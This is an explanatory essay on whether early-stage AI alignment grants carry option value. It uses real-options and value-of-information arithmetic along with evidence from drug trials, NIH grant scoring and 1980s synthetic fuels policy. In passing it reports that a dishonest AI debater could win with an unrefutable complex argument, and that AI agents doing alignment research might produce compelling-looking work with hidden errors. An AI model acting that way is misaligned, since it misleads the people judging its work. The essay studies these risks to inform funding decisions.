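# Does early alignment research reveal enough about its eventual promise to carry option value?

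## What does it mean for an alignment project to carry option value?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. Most of it falls into agendas, which are lines of research that each grow from one idea. In interpretability, for instance, researchers study a model's internal workings to understand what it is doing. In another agenda, called debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

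Funders often back such ideas with small grants. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs one of the larger programmes. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that drew more than 800 applications. One team of economists will study the incentives that shape how AI systems behave, and a group at Stanford wants to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. Grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI, which put £5.6 million into the fund.

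A grant of that size can test an idea, but it probably can't take the idea as far as use in the most advanced models. It may therefore serve as a pilot, a project's small first stage that a funder pays for before anyone decides whether to pay for the rest. The pilot may or may not justify the scale-up, which is the large follow-on investment in the rest of the project.

This arrangement resembles a financial option. Someone who buys an option on a share pays a small sum now for the right to buy the share later at a fixed price. The holder uses the right if the share rises, and loses only the small sum if it falls. A real option works the same way outside the financial markets. A smaller investment now buys the right, without the obligation, to make a later one. Research fits this pattern fairly well because funders pay for it in stages. *Funding criteria for research, development, and exploration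 projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1979) models this feature with a funder who can keep reviewing a project as new information arrives. Option value is the extra worth a project has because the funder can decide about the scale-up after learning more.

The analogy with a share option is imperfect because a grant for alignment research usually doesn't give the funder a right that others lack. Any funder could pay for the scale-up later, whether or not it paid for the pilot. The pilot mostly buys knowledge, and perhaps a team that is ready to grow. If the knowledge turns out to be poor, the pilot has little option value.

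### Two reasons to fund a pilot

A funder might pay for a pilot because its results could be valuable in themselves. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports basic alignment research. The donor thought that some of this research was unlikely to succeed but might prove critical if alignment turned out to be unusually hard. That reason concerns what the research itself might deliver and would hold even if nobody ever made a second grant, so a small chance of a large benefit doesn't by itself give a project option value.

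The other reason to fund a pilot is that it lets the funder decide afterwards whether to scale up. Suppose a funder is considering ten agendas. Two would eventually work and eight would not, but the funder can't tell which. Scaling up an agenda costs $20 million. One that works is worth $60 million to the funder, and one that fails is worth nothing. Scaling up all ten would cost $200 million and return $120 million, a loss of $80 million. Scaling up one at random would lose $8 million on average, so a funder who can learn nothing more should not scale up any of them.

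Now suppose the funder can first run a $1 million pilot of each agenda, and that the pilots produce nothing useful in themselves but show without error which two agendas work. The funder pays $10 million for ten pilots and $40 million for two scale-ups, collects $120 million, and ends up $70 million ahead. The gain comes entirely from being able to avoid scaling up the other eight agendas.

Suppose instead that all ten pilots look equally encouraging. The funder has spent $10 million and learned nothing, so its best choice is to stop funding the agendas. The pilots gave it no signal, meaning a result that could change its estimate of an agenda's eventual worth. An encouraging result is not a signal if doomed agendas produce it as often as good ones. Real pilots are presumably informative but imperfect, and how much error a funder can tolerate depends on the costs and payoffs.

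### When a pilot carries option value

The example works because several things are true of it at once:

- The worth of each agenda is uncertain. If the funder already knew which two would work, the pilots would have nothing to add.
- News arrives before the scale-up decision. A three-year pilot is no help to a funder who has to commit the rest of the money after one year.
- The news could change that decision. A funder might think the danger from AI so great that it would scale up after a bad result as readily as after a good one. For that funder the pilot is just a first instalment.
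- The first stage is cheap relative to the rest. At $8 million apiece, the ten pilots would eat up the whole gain.
- The funder is free to stop. If starting an agenda meant having to finish it, the funder would scale up all ten and end up $90 million down, which is worse than if it had never heard of pilots.

Keeping the freedom to stop a project is harder than it seems. The management scholars Adner and Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that splitting a large payment into smaller ones creates flexibility only if the project can be abandoned when the news is bad. Research gives people few clear occasions to do that, because failure is almost impossible to prove. A pilot that misses its target shows that one team, with a given budget, did not get there by a given date, and its supporters can always reply that more time or a different approach would work. Staff at one technology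 firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised as needing to end but that kept getting reprieves.

The remedy they describe is to fix milestones and deadlines in advance. But a funder who enforces them strictly may throw away discoveries that nobody was looking for when the project began.

One proposal for alignment funding follows this advice closely. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sketches a grant that starts at $5 million for a year, then rises to $14 million and later to $108 million. Before the first payment, the funder and the grantee agree on what evidence would justify the next one. By default, this is a graph showing that some measure of safety rises with spending on the project. If it turns out that projects can do well on every such measure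 without making anything safer, the post's author would take that as a sign to stop.

The first stage is about 4% of the $127 million total, and the terms for continuing are explicit, so the structure looks like a real option. How much option value it carries depends on the measure of safety. That measure is a proxy that can be tracked now for the alignment of a system nobody can test yet, and results on a bad proxy can rise as smoothly as results on a good one.

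### News from the pilot and news from outside

A funder can learn about an agenda in two ways, which Adner and Levinthal call "wait and see" and "act and see", and they have different implications for whether to pay for a pilot. The holder of a share option can wait and see, because the share price is public and the holder's actions don't affect it. A firm developing a new technology has to act and see, because much of what it learns comes from its own project.

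Alignment research involves both. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI who co-founded the research organisation Resolution, gave an example of each in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, both concerning debate. Some years ago at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. The project itself showed that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it, and the funder of a debate pilot could have acted on that finding.

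Irving's other example is that today's models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, while people can debate for hours. So nobody has yet seen how a long debate between very capable models would go. Better models will probably change that, and they will arrive whether or not anyone funds research on debate.

The return on a pilot includes only information that the funder would not have gotten without it. In the example of the ten agendas, if everyone will learn for free from the next generation of AI models which two work, a funder who skips the pilots and waits ends up $80 million ahead. A funder who pays for the pilots ends up only $70 million ahead, because they spent $10 million on information they would have gotten anyway.

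A new model provides no evidence about a method until someone has developed the method far enough to try it on the model, so outside news may be of little use without some earlier work. It may also be impossible to start a scale-up from nothing on the day the news arrives, in which case a pilot could be worth funding because it trains people. That is a reasonable argument for small grants, but it concerns readiness and would hold even if the pilot revealed nothing about whether the idea is any good.

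### The dispute

People who work on alignment disagree about how much news of the useful kind a pilot can produce.

Some people think early work shows which ideas are good. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". On this view, AI progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so researchers can learn from each mistake before the next one. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, took a related position in conversations that Irving dates to 2018 or 2019. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. If so, a method's success on a small model is decent evidence that it will work on a large one.

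This side can also cite *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes AI agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour measurable by public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. A funder can compare methods now, at least for failures that can be measured this way.

The other side holds that an agenda's worth stays hidden until AI systems are near-transformative, meaning close to being able to do most research and economic work without people. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models pass human level and people can no longer follow what the models are doing, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly observes that researchers have not really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people, because they can still check a current model's work by reading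 it. Early results might also mislead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do alignment research, their output could look compelling and still contain critical errors that nobody has spotted.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* studied ten failures, but it doesn't settle the matter. It acknowledges that its tests are proxies, and it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

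Neither side needs an extreme version of its view. Irving distrusts extrapolation from today's models, yet Resolution plans small experiments to expose future obstacles early, which would make little sense if early work could reveal nothing. Sceptics can accept that evidence about an agenda's promise does arrive and still argue that it comes mostly from outside the pilot, as AI systems improve, and late enough that a funder may have little time left to scale up.

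How late that would be depends on how far off near-transformative systems are, and estimates in late 2026 differ widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), and its agents already complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By contrast, an expert panel cited in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gave a median of 2050 for AI that outdoes top experts at 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. However, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had predicted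 slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

If the earliest of these dates is right, a two-year pilot that starts today will produce results after the outside news arrives. If the panel is right, a funder has time for several rounds of pilots before that news.

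## How much must a pilot reveal to be worth its cost?

The pilots in the ten-agenda example revealed either everything or nothing. A funder needs a way to tell whether a pilot that reveals only part of the answer is worth its cost. Economists worked out much of the arithmetic for this around 1980, partly with new energy technologies in mind. Their formulas apply quite well to alignment research, but the inputs are much harder to find.

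### One chance to stop

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, set out a very simple version of this problem before asking whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. A project has two stages, which cost K₁ and K₂, and it pays out only if the funder completes both. The reward is the sum of two independent parts, R₁ and R₂. The funder learns R₁ after stage one and R₂ after stage two.

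R₁ is equally likely to be σ₁ above or σ₁ below its average, and R₂ is equally likely to be σ₂ above or σ₂ below its own. So σ₁ measures how far stage one moves the funder's estimate of the whole project. If stage one is a pilot, σ₁ is how much the pilot reveals.

Call the average total reward M. A funder who had to commit to both stages at the start would go ahead only if M were greater than K₁ + K₂. Suppose it isn't, but the funder can stop after stage one. Good news raises the expected reward to M + σ₁, and the funder then pays K₂ to finish. Bad news lowers it to M − σ₁, and the funder stops and collects nothing. Good news comes half the time and the funder pays K₁ either way, so starting the project is worth

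½ × (M + σ₁ − K₂) − K₁

which is above zero when

M + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.

The cost of the pilot counts twice because, on average, the funder has to pay for two pilots to get one with good news.

Suppose a project has an average reward of 10, a pilot that costs 1 and a scale-up that costs 12. Committing to both from the start would lose 3 on average. If σ₁ is 6, good news from the pilot raises the expected reward to 16, which is 4 more than the scale-up costs. A half chance of gaining 4 is worth 2, so the funder is 1 ahead after paying for the pilot. If σ₁ is 3, good news raises the expected reward only to 13. A half chance of gaining 1 is worth 0.5, so the funder ends up 0.5 behind. The pilot breaks even when σ₁ is 4. When σ₁ is below 2, the expected reward stays under 12 even after good news, so the funder would never scale up, whatever the pilot showed.

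The same calculation works for the proposal for $100 million grants, which starts with $5 million and continues with another $122 million. If we treat the later payments as a single scale-up and the funder values the average project at $100 million, paying for everything at once would lose $27 million on average. Assuming good news comes half the time, the first year is worth funding only if that news would raise the funder's estimate by at least $32 million.

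None of this depends on the size of σ₂, because the funder learns R₂ only after paying for the scale-up. A very uncertain project can therefore have little option value if nearly all its uncertainty is in the second stage. Keisler and Mang (2010), in *Innovation Options and Organizational Capabilities*, reach the same conclusion in a model of corporate research, where two projects with equal resolvable uncertainty have equal option value even if one is far more uncertain overall. They also distinguish what a project could reveal from what the organisation running it is able to learn. An alignment funder without the expertise to interpret a pilot's result might have a small σ₁ even where a specialist would learn a lot.

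On the other hand, a pilot doesn't have to resolve most of the uncertainty to break even. Suppose the reward in the example has an overall standard deviation of 10, meaning that outcomes typically land about 10 away from the average. The variance is the square of that, 100. Variances of independent parts add up, so a pilot with a σ₁ of 4 accounts for 16 of the 100 and can break even with 84% of the variance unresolved.

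### Many chances to stop

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, the funder can review the project continuously. At any moment the funder expects a benefit of μ from the finished project, and the true benefit follows a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ. Finishing will cost a further C. As work goes on, news moves μ up or down. They assume that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so a project that is halfway through its budget has half its original spread.

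Under these assumptions the funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least as large as μ.

This rule is hard to grasp intuitively. Weitzman and colleagues, who apply an equivalent formula to coal fuel, admit that they have no simple explanation for it. But its behaviour makes sense. When σ is tiny, the values of Y above a positive μ are nearly all just above it, so the rule reduces to whether the expected benefit covers the cost, which is the test for a funder who can't stop partway. A larger σ raises the average of those values, so the funder can accept a lower μ. With an expected benefit of 10 and a remaining cost of 13, the project is worth continuing if σ is at least about 6.8.

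If μ is zero, the right-hand side is the average of the upper half of the bell curve, or about 0.8σ. So the funder should continue if σ is at least about 1.25 times C. The project is worth funding even though its average value is zero before costs, because the funder can abandon it if it turns out badly.

A funder following this rule will abandon many projects. In the two-stage example, the funder stops half the time. Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling the money spent on abandoned projects wasted, because the chance to stop is what made those projects worth starting.

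An uneventful project is a harder case. If μ is positive and never changes, the funder keeps going, because each payment reduces the remaining cost. If μ is negative, perhaps because the finished method would probably give developers false confidence, the funder should quit unless results improve, even if progress is steady.

The value of reviewing a project also depends on the number of reviews. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would be almost as good as continuous review. When they allowed only one stopping point, after the whole development programme, the largest cost disadvantage at which coal fuel was still worth developing fell by more than half.

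Roberts and Weitzman then add another source of uncertainty about the benefit, which no amount of research can remove, and find that the rule doesn't change. The σ in the formula covers only the uncertainty that the programme itself can resolve. This could be a severe restriction for alignment. If an agenda's worth depends partly on how some future AI system behaves, and no experiment in the programme can show that, the funder has to leave that uncertainty out of σ, however large it is.

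### Late resolution

Roberts and Weitzman assumed that spread falls in step with remaining cost mostly for convenience. The assumption gives a neat answer, and little was known about how research reduces uncertainty. They mention that the economist Klein had suggested that uncertainty falls faster than remaining cost, while the economist Scherer thought the reverse was likely in many cases.

Their more general version is

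σ = k × C^γ

where k is a constant and γ (gamma) sets the timing of the news. With γ equal to 1, the spread falls in step with the remaining cost. With γ above 1, the news comes early. Their example is a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models settle a lot for little money. With γ below 1, the spread falls more slowly than the remaining cost. This is late resolution, the case in which most uncertainty about a project's worth disappears only near its end.

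After a project has spent three quarters of its budget, a quarter of the original spread remains if γ is 1, half if γ is ½, and about 71% if γ is ¼.

In the two-stage example, the pilot costs 1 out of a total of 13, and σ₁ has to reach 4 for it to break even. To show how late resolution affects the pilot, the table gives the overall spread a project would need to reach that σ₁ under each of these patterns.

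| γ | Spread left after the pilot | σ₁ as a share of the overall spread | Overall spread needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 52% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 92% | 38% | 10.4 |
| ½ | 96% | 28% | 14.4 |
| ¼ | 98% | 20% | 20.2 |

(The two percentages in each row add up to more than 100% because variances add and standard deviations don't.)

A pilot that uses 8% of the budget can move the funder's estimate by a fair amount even when γ is ½. But when γ is ¼, the project's uncertainty must be about twice as large to justify a pilot as when γ is 1. As γ approaches zero, the required uncertainty grows without limit.

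Late resolution matters most for large projects. Roberts and Weitzman show that when γ is below 1, the lowest acceptable μ approaches the full cost as the project gets longer. At the start of a long enough project, the freedom to stop later adds almost nothing, so the funder might as well ask whether the expected benefit covers the full cost. Near the end, the funder still has a lot to learn and little left to pay, and should nearly always finish the project.

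If every stage costs the same and reveals the same amount, γ is ½. Roberts and Weitzman call this a natural lower bound in many circumstances, because a funder who can choose the order of the stages will put the most informative ones first. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* similarly recommends that people planning their own research start with the steps that provide the most information per unit of time. Suppose a project needs two steps, one that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and another that takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the short step saves 4.2 hours on average, because 35% of the time it fails and makes the long step unnecessary. Starting with the long step saves only 0.2 hours.

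A project can still have a γ below ½ if something fixes the order of its stages. That could easily happen in alignment. If the decisive test of a method must be run on a near-transformative system, nobody can run it early. Researchers can resolve other uncertainties sooner, such as whether the method works on any model at all. So before paying for a pilot, a funder should ask which of the problems that might make the agenda fail can be tested for now, and how much of the total uncertainty they account for.

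### A pilot with a yes-or-no result

Few funders could put a number on σ₁. It may be easier to ask how often a pilot would give the right answer.

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of working, and is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. The pilot costs 1 and the scale-up costs 15. Without a pilot, the funder shouldn't scale up, because it would pay 15 for an expected return of 10. Scaling up would break even at a 15% chance of success.

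Suppose the pilot's result is either encouraging or discouraging. If the result is always right, the funder goes ahead one time in ten and makes 85, which is worth 8.5 on average. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves 7.5.

Suppose a funder pilots 100 such agendas, and each pilot has an 80% chance of being right. Ten of the agendas would work, and about eight of those get encouraging results. So do about 18 of the 90 that would fail. The funder scales up all 26 for 390 and collects 800 from the eight that work. After subtracting the 100 spent on pilots, the funder gains 310, or 3.1 per agenda. An encouraging result raises an agenda's chance of success from 10% to about 31%.

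At 60% the pilot becomes useless. It gives encouraging results for six agendas that would work and 36 that wouldn't, and scaling up all 42 would cost 630 and return only 600. An encouraging result raises the chance of success to 14.3%, but the funder needs 15%. The funder should therefore ignore the result, and the entire cost of the pilot is lost.

This is a known problem in economics. According to Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that under certain conditions the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that this happens because one decision is usually best over a range of beliefs, so news that leaves someone inside that range can't improve the decision. Here the range runs from 0% to 15%.

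The strength of a pilot's result is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the result appears when an agenda would eventually work as when it would not. A pilot that is right 80% of the time gives encouraging results for 80% of the agendas that would work and 20% of those that would not, so an encouraging result has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the pilot is right only 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5.

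To update, the funder multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Raising a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 15% (odds of 3 to 17) takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.59, which a pilot reaches if it is right a little over 61% of the time. To also repay its cost of 1, it has to be right about 66% of the time.

Making a pilot cheaper can lower the threshold it must meet from 66% to 61%, but no further. Below 61%, even a free pilot would be worthless because its result would be too weak to change the decision. Low cost alone therefore doesn't justify a small grant, though funders sometimes defend small grants that way.

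### When good and bad news differ in strength

A pilot might be much better at recognising good agendas than bad ones, or the reverse, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. The figure can also be misleading. If an agenda has a 10% chance of success, a pilot that always came out discouraging would be right 90% of the time but have no value.

So it helps to use two numbers. Let h be the share of good agendas that get an encouraging result and f the share of bad agendas that do. If the funder acts on encouraging results, the pilot in the example is worth

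8.5h − 13.5f − 1.

The first term is the average gain from agendas that work, and the second is the average loss from scaling up agendas that don't.

Suppose nearly every idea looks good early on, so the pilot succeeds for about 99% of good agendas but also for about 80% of bad ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.24 and raises the chance that the agenda will work from 10% to 12%. A failure is 20 times as common among bad agendas as among good ones, so it lowers the chance to about half a percent. That is strong evidence, but this funder wasn't going to scale up anyway. Neither result changes the funder's decision, so the funder loses the full cost of the pilot.

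The same pilot is worth its cost to a funder who starts out thinking that the agenda has a 30% chance of working. This funder would scale up without a pilot, for an expected gain of 15, but would stop if the pilot failed. Out of 1,000 such agendas, it would drop 143, which saves 2,145 in scale-up costs and gives up 300 from the three that would have worked. After paying for the pilots, the funder gains about 0.8 more per agenda than it would by scaling up without them.

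The opposite kind of pilot uses a demanding test that only 30% of good agendas and 2% of bad ones pass. A pass raises a 10% chance that the agenda is good to 62.5%, while a failure lowers it only to about 7%, because most good agendas fail too. The sceptical funder who gained nothing from the easy test gains about 1.3 from this one.

Funders should therefore choose a test based on what they would do without one. A funder who wouldn't otherwise scale up an agenda needs a test that bad agendas rarely pass, even if many good ones fail it, while a funder already inclined to scale up needs a test that good agendas rarely fail.

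Whitmeyer proves a more general version of this point. If people get whichever information is most useful for their decision, even a very small amount has some value. In the example, a pilot that proved one in eight good agendas to be good, and never gave encouraging news about a bad one, would just about repay its cost, even though it would produce encouraging news only once in every 80 attempts. A pilot that was right 60% of the time would produce encouraging news far more often but repay none of its cost.

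Easy success seems quite plausible in alignment research, since a team can often find some setting where its method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI agents could produce alignment research that looks compelling but has hidden errors. If they do, f will rise further.

But failures may be weak evidence too, because, as Adner and Levinthal noted, supporters can always reply that another attempt would work. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* roughly estimates that one failed experiment might cover only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. The essay gives much more weight to a solid argument that the approach can't work, or to an explanation of what caused the failure. So a funder could learn very little from a pilot that gets a poor result without explaining it, while a pilot that finds the underlying obstacle might rule out a whole agenda.

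### How much depends on the guesses

The thresholds of 61% and 66% depend on one set of made-up numbers. The next table varies the chance of success and the payoff, while keeping the cost of the pilot at 1 and the cost of the scale-up at 15. The pilots are again equally accurate about good and bad agendas. The three middle columns show the pilot's net value compared with the funder's best choice without one.

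| Chance of success | Payoff | Best choice without a pilot | Perfect pilot | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Accuracy needed to repay the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Don't scale up | −0.15 | −1 | −1 | Impossible |
| 5% | 100 | Don't scale up | 3.25 | −0.45 | −1 | 82% |
| 10% | 100 | Don't scale up | 7.5 | 3.1 | −1 | 66% |
| 15% | 100 | Either | 11.75 | 6.65 | 1.55 | 54% |
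| 30% | 100 | Scale up | 9.5 | 2.3 | −1 | 74% |
| 10% | 50 | Don't scale up | 2.5 | −0.9 | −1 | 85% |
| 10% | 200 | Scale up | 12.5 | 6.1 | −0.3 | 61% |
| 10% | 1,000 | Scale up | 12.5 | −1 | −1 | 89% |
| 1% | 1,000 | Don't scale up | 8.85 | 3.9 | −1 | 64% |

Pilots are most valuable when the funder is close to undecided. With a 15% chance of a payoff of 100, scaling up and walking away are equally good, and even a pilot that is right 60% of the time is worth its cost. The further the chance is from 15% in either direction, the stronger the pilot's evidence has to be. Keisler and Mang also find that option value is highest when a project's expected value is near the point where the decision would flip.

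This complicates a common defense of speculative work, that the stakes are enormous. Raising the payoff from 100 to 200 makes the pilot more valuable. Raising it to 1,000 makes a pilot that is right 80% of the time worthless, because the funder would scale up even after a discouraging result. So although high stakes strengthen the case for funding the research, past a certain point they weaken the case for testing it first. High stakes support a pilot best when the chance of success is also tiny. An agenda with a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 needs about as accurate a pilot as an agenda with a 10% chance of being worth 100.

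Of these inputs, only the costs appear in a budget, and even the cost of a scale-up is uncertain several years ahead. The chance of success and the payoff are both guesses. Estimating the payoff requires putting a price on safer AI and judging how much of that safety other agendas would have delivered anyway. Estimates of how much a pilot reveals aren't much better than guesses. Even for coal fuel, a technology engineers already knew how to build, Weitzman and colleagues couldn't find such an estimate in the literature and had to infer one from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists.

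A funder can still work backwards from the decision to the evidence it needs. If it thinks an agenda has a 5% chance of being worth 100, it should scale up only if the pilot produces an encouraging result that is more than 3.4 times as likely from a good agenda as from a bad one. It can ask the people proposing the pilot what result they expect and whether that result would meet this threshold. Checking their answer would require a record of agendas whose outcomes are known, including those that failed.

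## In other fields, do early results predict later ones, and do funders act on them?

Medicine has a long record of research agendas that clearly worked or failed, which alignment research is too young to have. Drug companies pay for trials in stages and can stop after each, and health agencies have scored research proposals for decades and then seen the results. A failed American energy programme from the 1980s is also useful because economists estimated at the outset how much it was worth spending to find out whether the idea was any good.

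### Drug trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. According to *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, researchers in Phase I generally give rising doses to a few healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. In Phase II they give the drug to a small group of patients to see whether it works and at what dose. In Phase III they give more patients the dose that doctors would prescribe, so the trial comes close to the drug's final use.

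*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports how often drugs passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, across 10,954 programmes that each tested one drug against one disease. A drug entering Phase I had a 6.7% chance of approval. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pass rates.

| Stage | What it mainly measures | Share that pass | Chance of approval after a pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
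|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety | 47.3% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Effect in a few patients | 28.0% | 50% | 6.2 |
| Phase III | Effect in many patients | 55.0% | 92% | 11 |
| Regulator's review | Evidence from the trials | 91.8% | 100% | n/a |

Some of the rise in the last column is automatic, because a drug must pass every stage to be approved and has fewer stages left after each pass.

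A fairer comparison is between Phase I now and in the past, because the trials have changed. In 2006–08, when Phase I was mostly a safety check, more than 75% of drugs passed. Companies have since begun to enrol patients at this stage and look for early signs that the drug works, and by 2021–23 fewer than 40% passed. If about 10% of drugs in the earlier period eventually won approval, as a widely cited 2014 estimate found, a pass then had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

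That comparison makes the new Phase I look better than it is if it also rejects drugs that would have worked, since nobody finds out about those. Better screening at the start should also have raised the success rates of later phases, but Chancellor found that they fell. This may be because companies have already developed the easy drugs and moved on to harder diseases. More recently, IQVIA (2026) found that success rates across the industry were steady.

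The ratios are rough for other reasons too. Companies often drop a drug because it wouldn't sell, even though it might work. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also point to biases in how analysts count moves from one phase to the next.

Still, drug companies clearly act on early results. More than half of programmes end at Phase I, and nearly three quarters of the rest end at Phase II. Drug development is about as close as real research gets to the staged funding that economists describe, with some unusual advantages. Each phase has a defined end, the company decides beforehand what to measure, and an independent regulator makes the final judgement.

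### Animal tests

Researchers usually try a treatment on animals first. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) covers 122 reviews of 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won approval.

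The same analysis found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, despite the 5% approval rate. The 86% covers only treatments that had at least five animal studies and had also reached human trials. A human study could count as positive on any outcome, including a secondary one, while regulators look for evidence that patients get better. So animal results seem to predict encouraging results in human studies fairly well, and approval much less well.

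The reviews suggest some of what goes wrong between animal studies and human trials. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, while human patients received it after about 19.4 minutes. A virus meant to attack cancer shrank 80% to 100% of tumours in animals, but between none and 24% in people. For 37 stroke treatments, the measured benefit fell from animal studies to early human trials, and fell again in Phase III.

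Funders can also check for results too early. Among treatments that reached a human study, the median wait after the first animal study was five years, so a funder who checked at five years would have seen that about half had not yet reached one. The longest wait for approval was 34 years.

A treatment sometimes turns out to be useful for a condition other than the one it was meant for. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed treatments for acute injuries that researchers had first tried on rodents. Of 83 drugs with enough human evidence to classify, three were new drugs approved for the injury in question. Another 29 were approved for a different condition, though some of these, such as statins, were already common medicines. A funder who judged each project only by its original aim would have counted nearly all 83 as failures.

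### Scores for grant proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ask panels of scientists to score research proposals and mostly fund the ones that score best. The panels score proposals at an even earlier stage than a pilot, when they can see a plan and the applicant's record but no results from the project.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Better scores went with better outcomes, even after the study controlled for differences between applicants. Among similar applicants, a score one standard deviation better predicted 8% more publications, 16% more citations and 15% more patents, according to slides on the study hosted by COSSA (2015). *What does peer review know?* (Clancy) notes that other studies also find that such scores predict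 impact.

These differences are modest, and they may disappear among the best-scoring grants, where the NIH most needs to tell projects apart. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored in the top 20%, and found that within this group the scores were poor at identifying the more productive projects. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, describes the result as barely better than chance and cites two smaller NIH studies with similar findings.

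The two findings are compatible, because panels may be able to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one without being able to rank the strong ones. But the NIH funded only about 16% of new applications in 2014, according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, so the hard decisions were all between strong proposals. A score that only separates the top fifth from the rest is little help to a funder who can't afford the whole top fifth. UK AISI's Alignment Project was even more selective, with 60 awards from more than 800 applications.

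Even a good prediction of citations might not be very useful. Li and Agha counted output from the first five years after the award, but the NIH's purpose is to improve health, which can take far longer. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that comparing scores with citation counts isn't a valid test of peer review at all. Nobody has data on the rejected proposals, so these studies can't show how many good ideas the panels missed.

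The medical evidence suggests that early results predict better when the test resembles the final use. A company learns more from a trial in patients than from a safety check, and the measured benefit of a stroke drug shrinks as test conditions become more like those of real patients. A panel reading a proposal has no test results from the project, and its scores have almost no predictive value among strong proposals.

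However, later trials are also larger and usually better run than early tests, so resemblance isn't the only difference. Ineichen and colleagues report that reviewers blamed the shrinking stroke results partly on animal studies without randomisation or blinding, and on samples that were too small. Some early tests could probably become more informative just by being done properly.

### Synthetic fuels

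An early test can be very realistic and still not measure what matters. When Weitzman and colleagues studied liquid fuel from coal in 1981, estimates of its cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. They estimated that building and running one full-sized plant would remove most of the reducible uncertainty about the process it used, and would need a subsidy of $2 billion to $3 billion. They therefore considered a $10 billion programme of three to five plants, each using a different process.

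They calculated that the programme was worth starting if people expected coal fuel to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil ten years later. An industry wouldn't be worth building if the fuel cost $11 more than oil, but the plants might show that the fuel was cheaper than expected.

In mid-1980 coal fuel cost about $44 and oil $30, a gap of $14. If the gap stayed there, the government shouldn't spend anything. But if half the cost of coal fuel rose with the price of oil, and oil rose by more than 3.2% a year after inflation, the gap would fall below $11 in time. Weitzman and colleagues thought this plausible and recommended starting the programme, watching the results, and dropping it if the outlook didn't improve.

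Hans Landsberg's *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, describes how Congress passed a law in 1980 that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and allotted it $88 billion, with a little under $20 billion available at once. The law set production targets of at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and it barred the government from closing the corporation before September 1992. Landsberg thought the main goal should have been learning rather than output.

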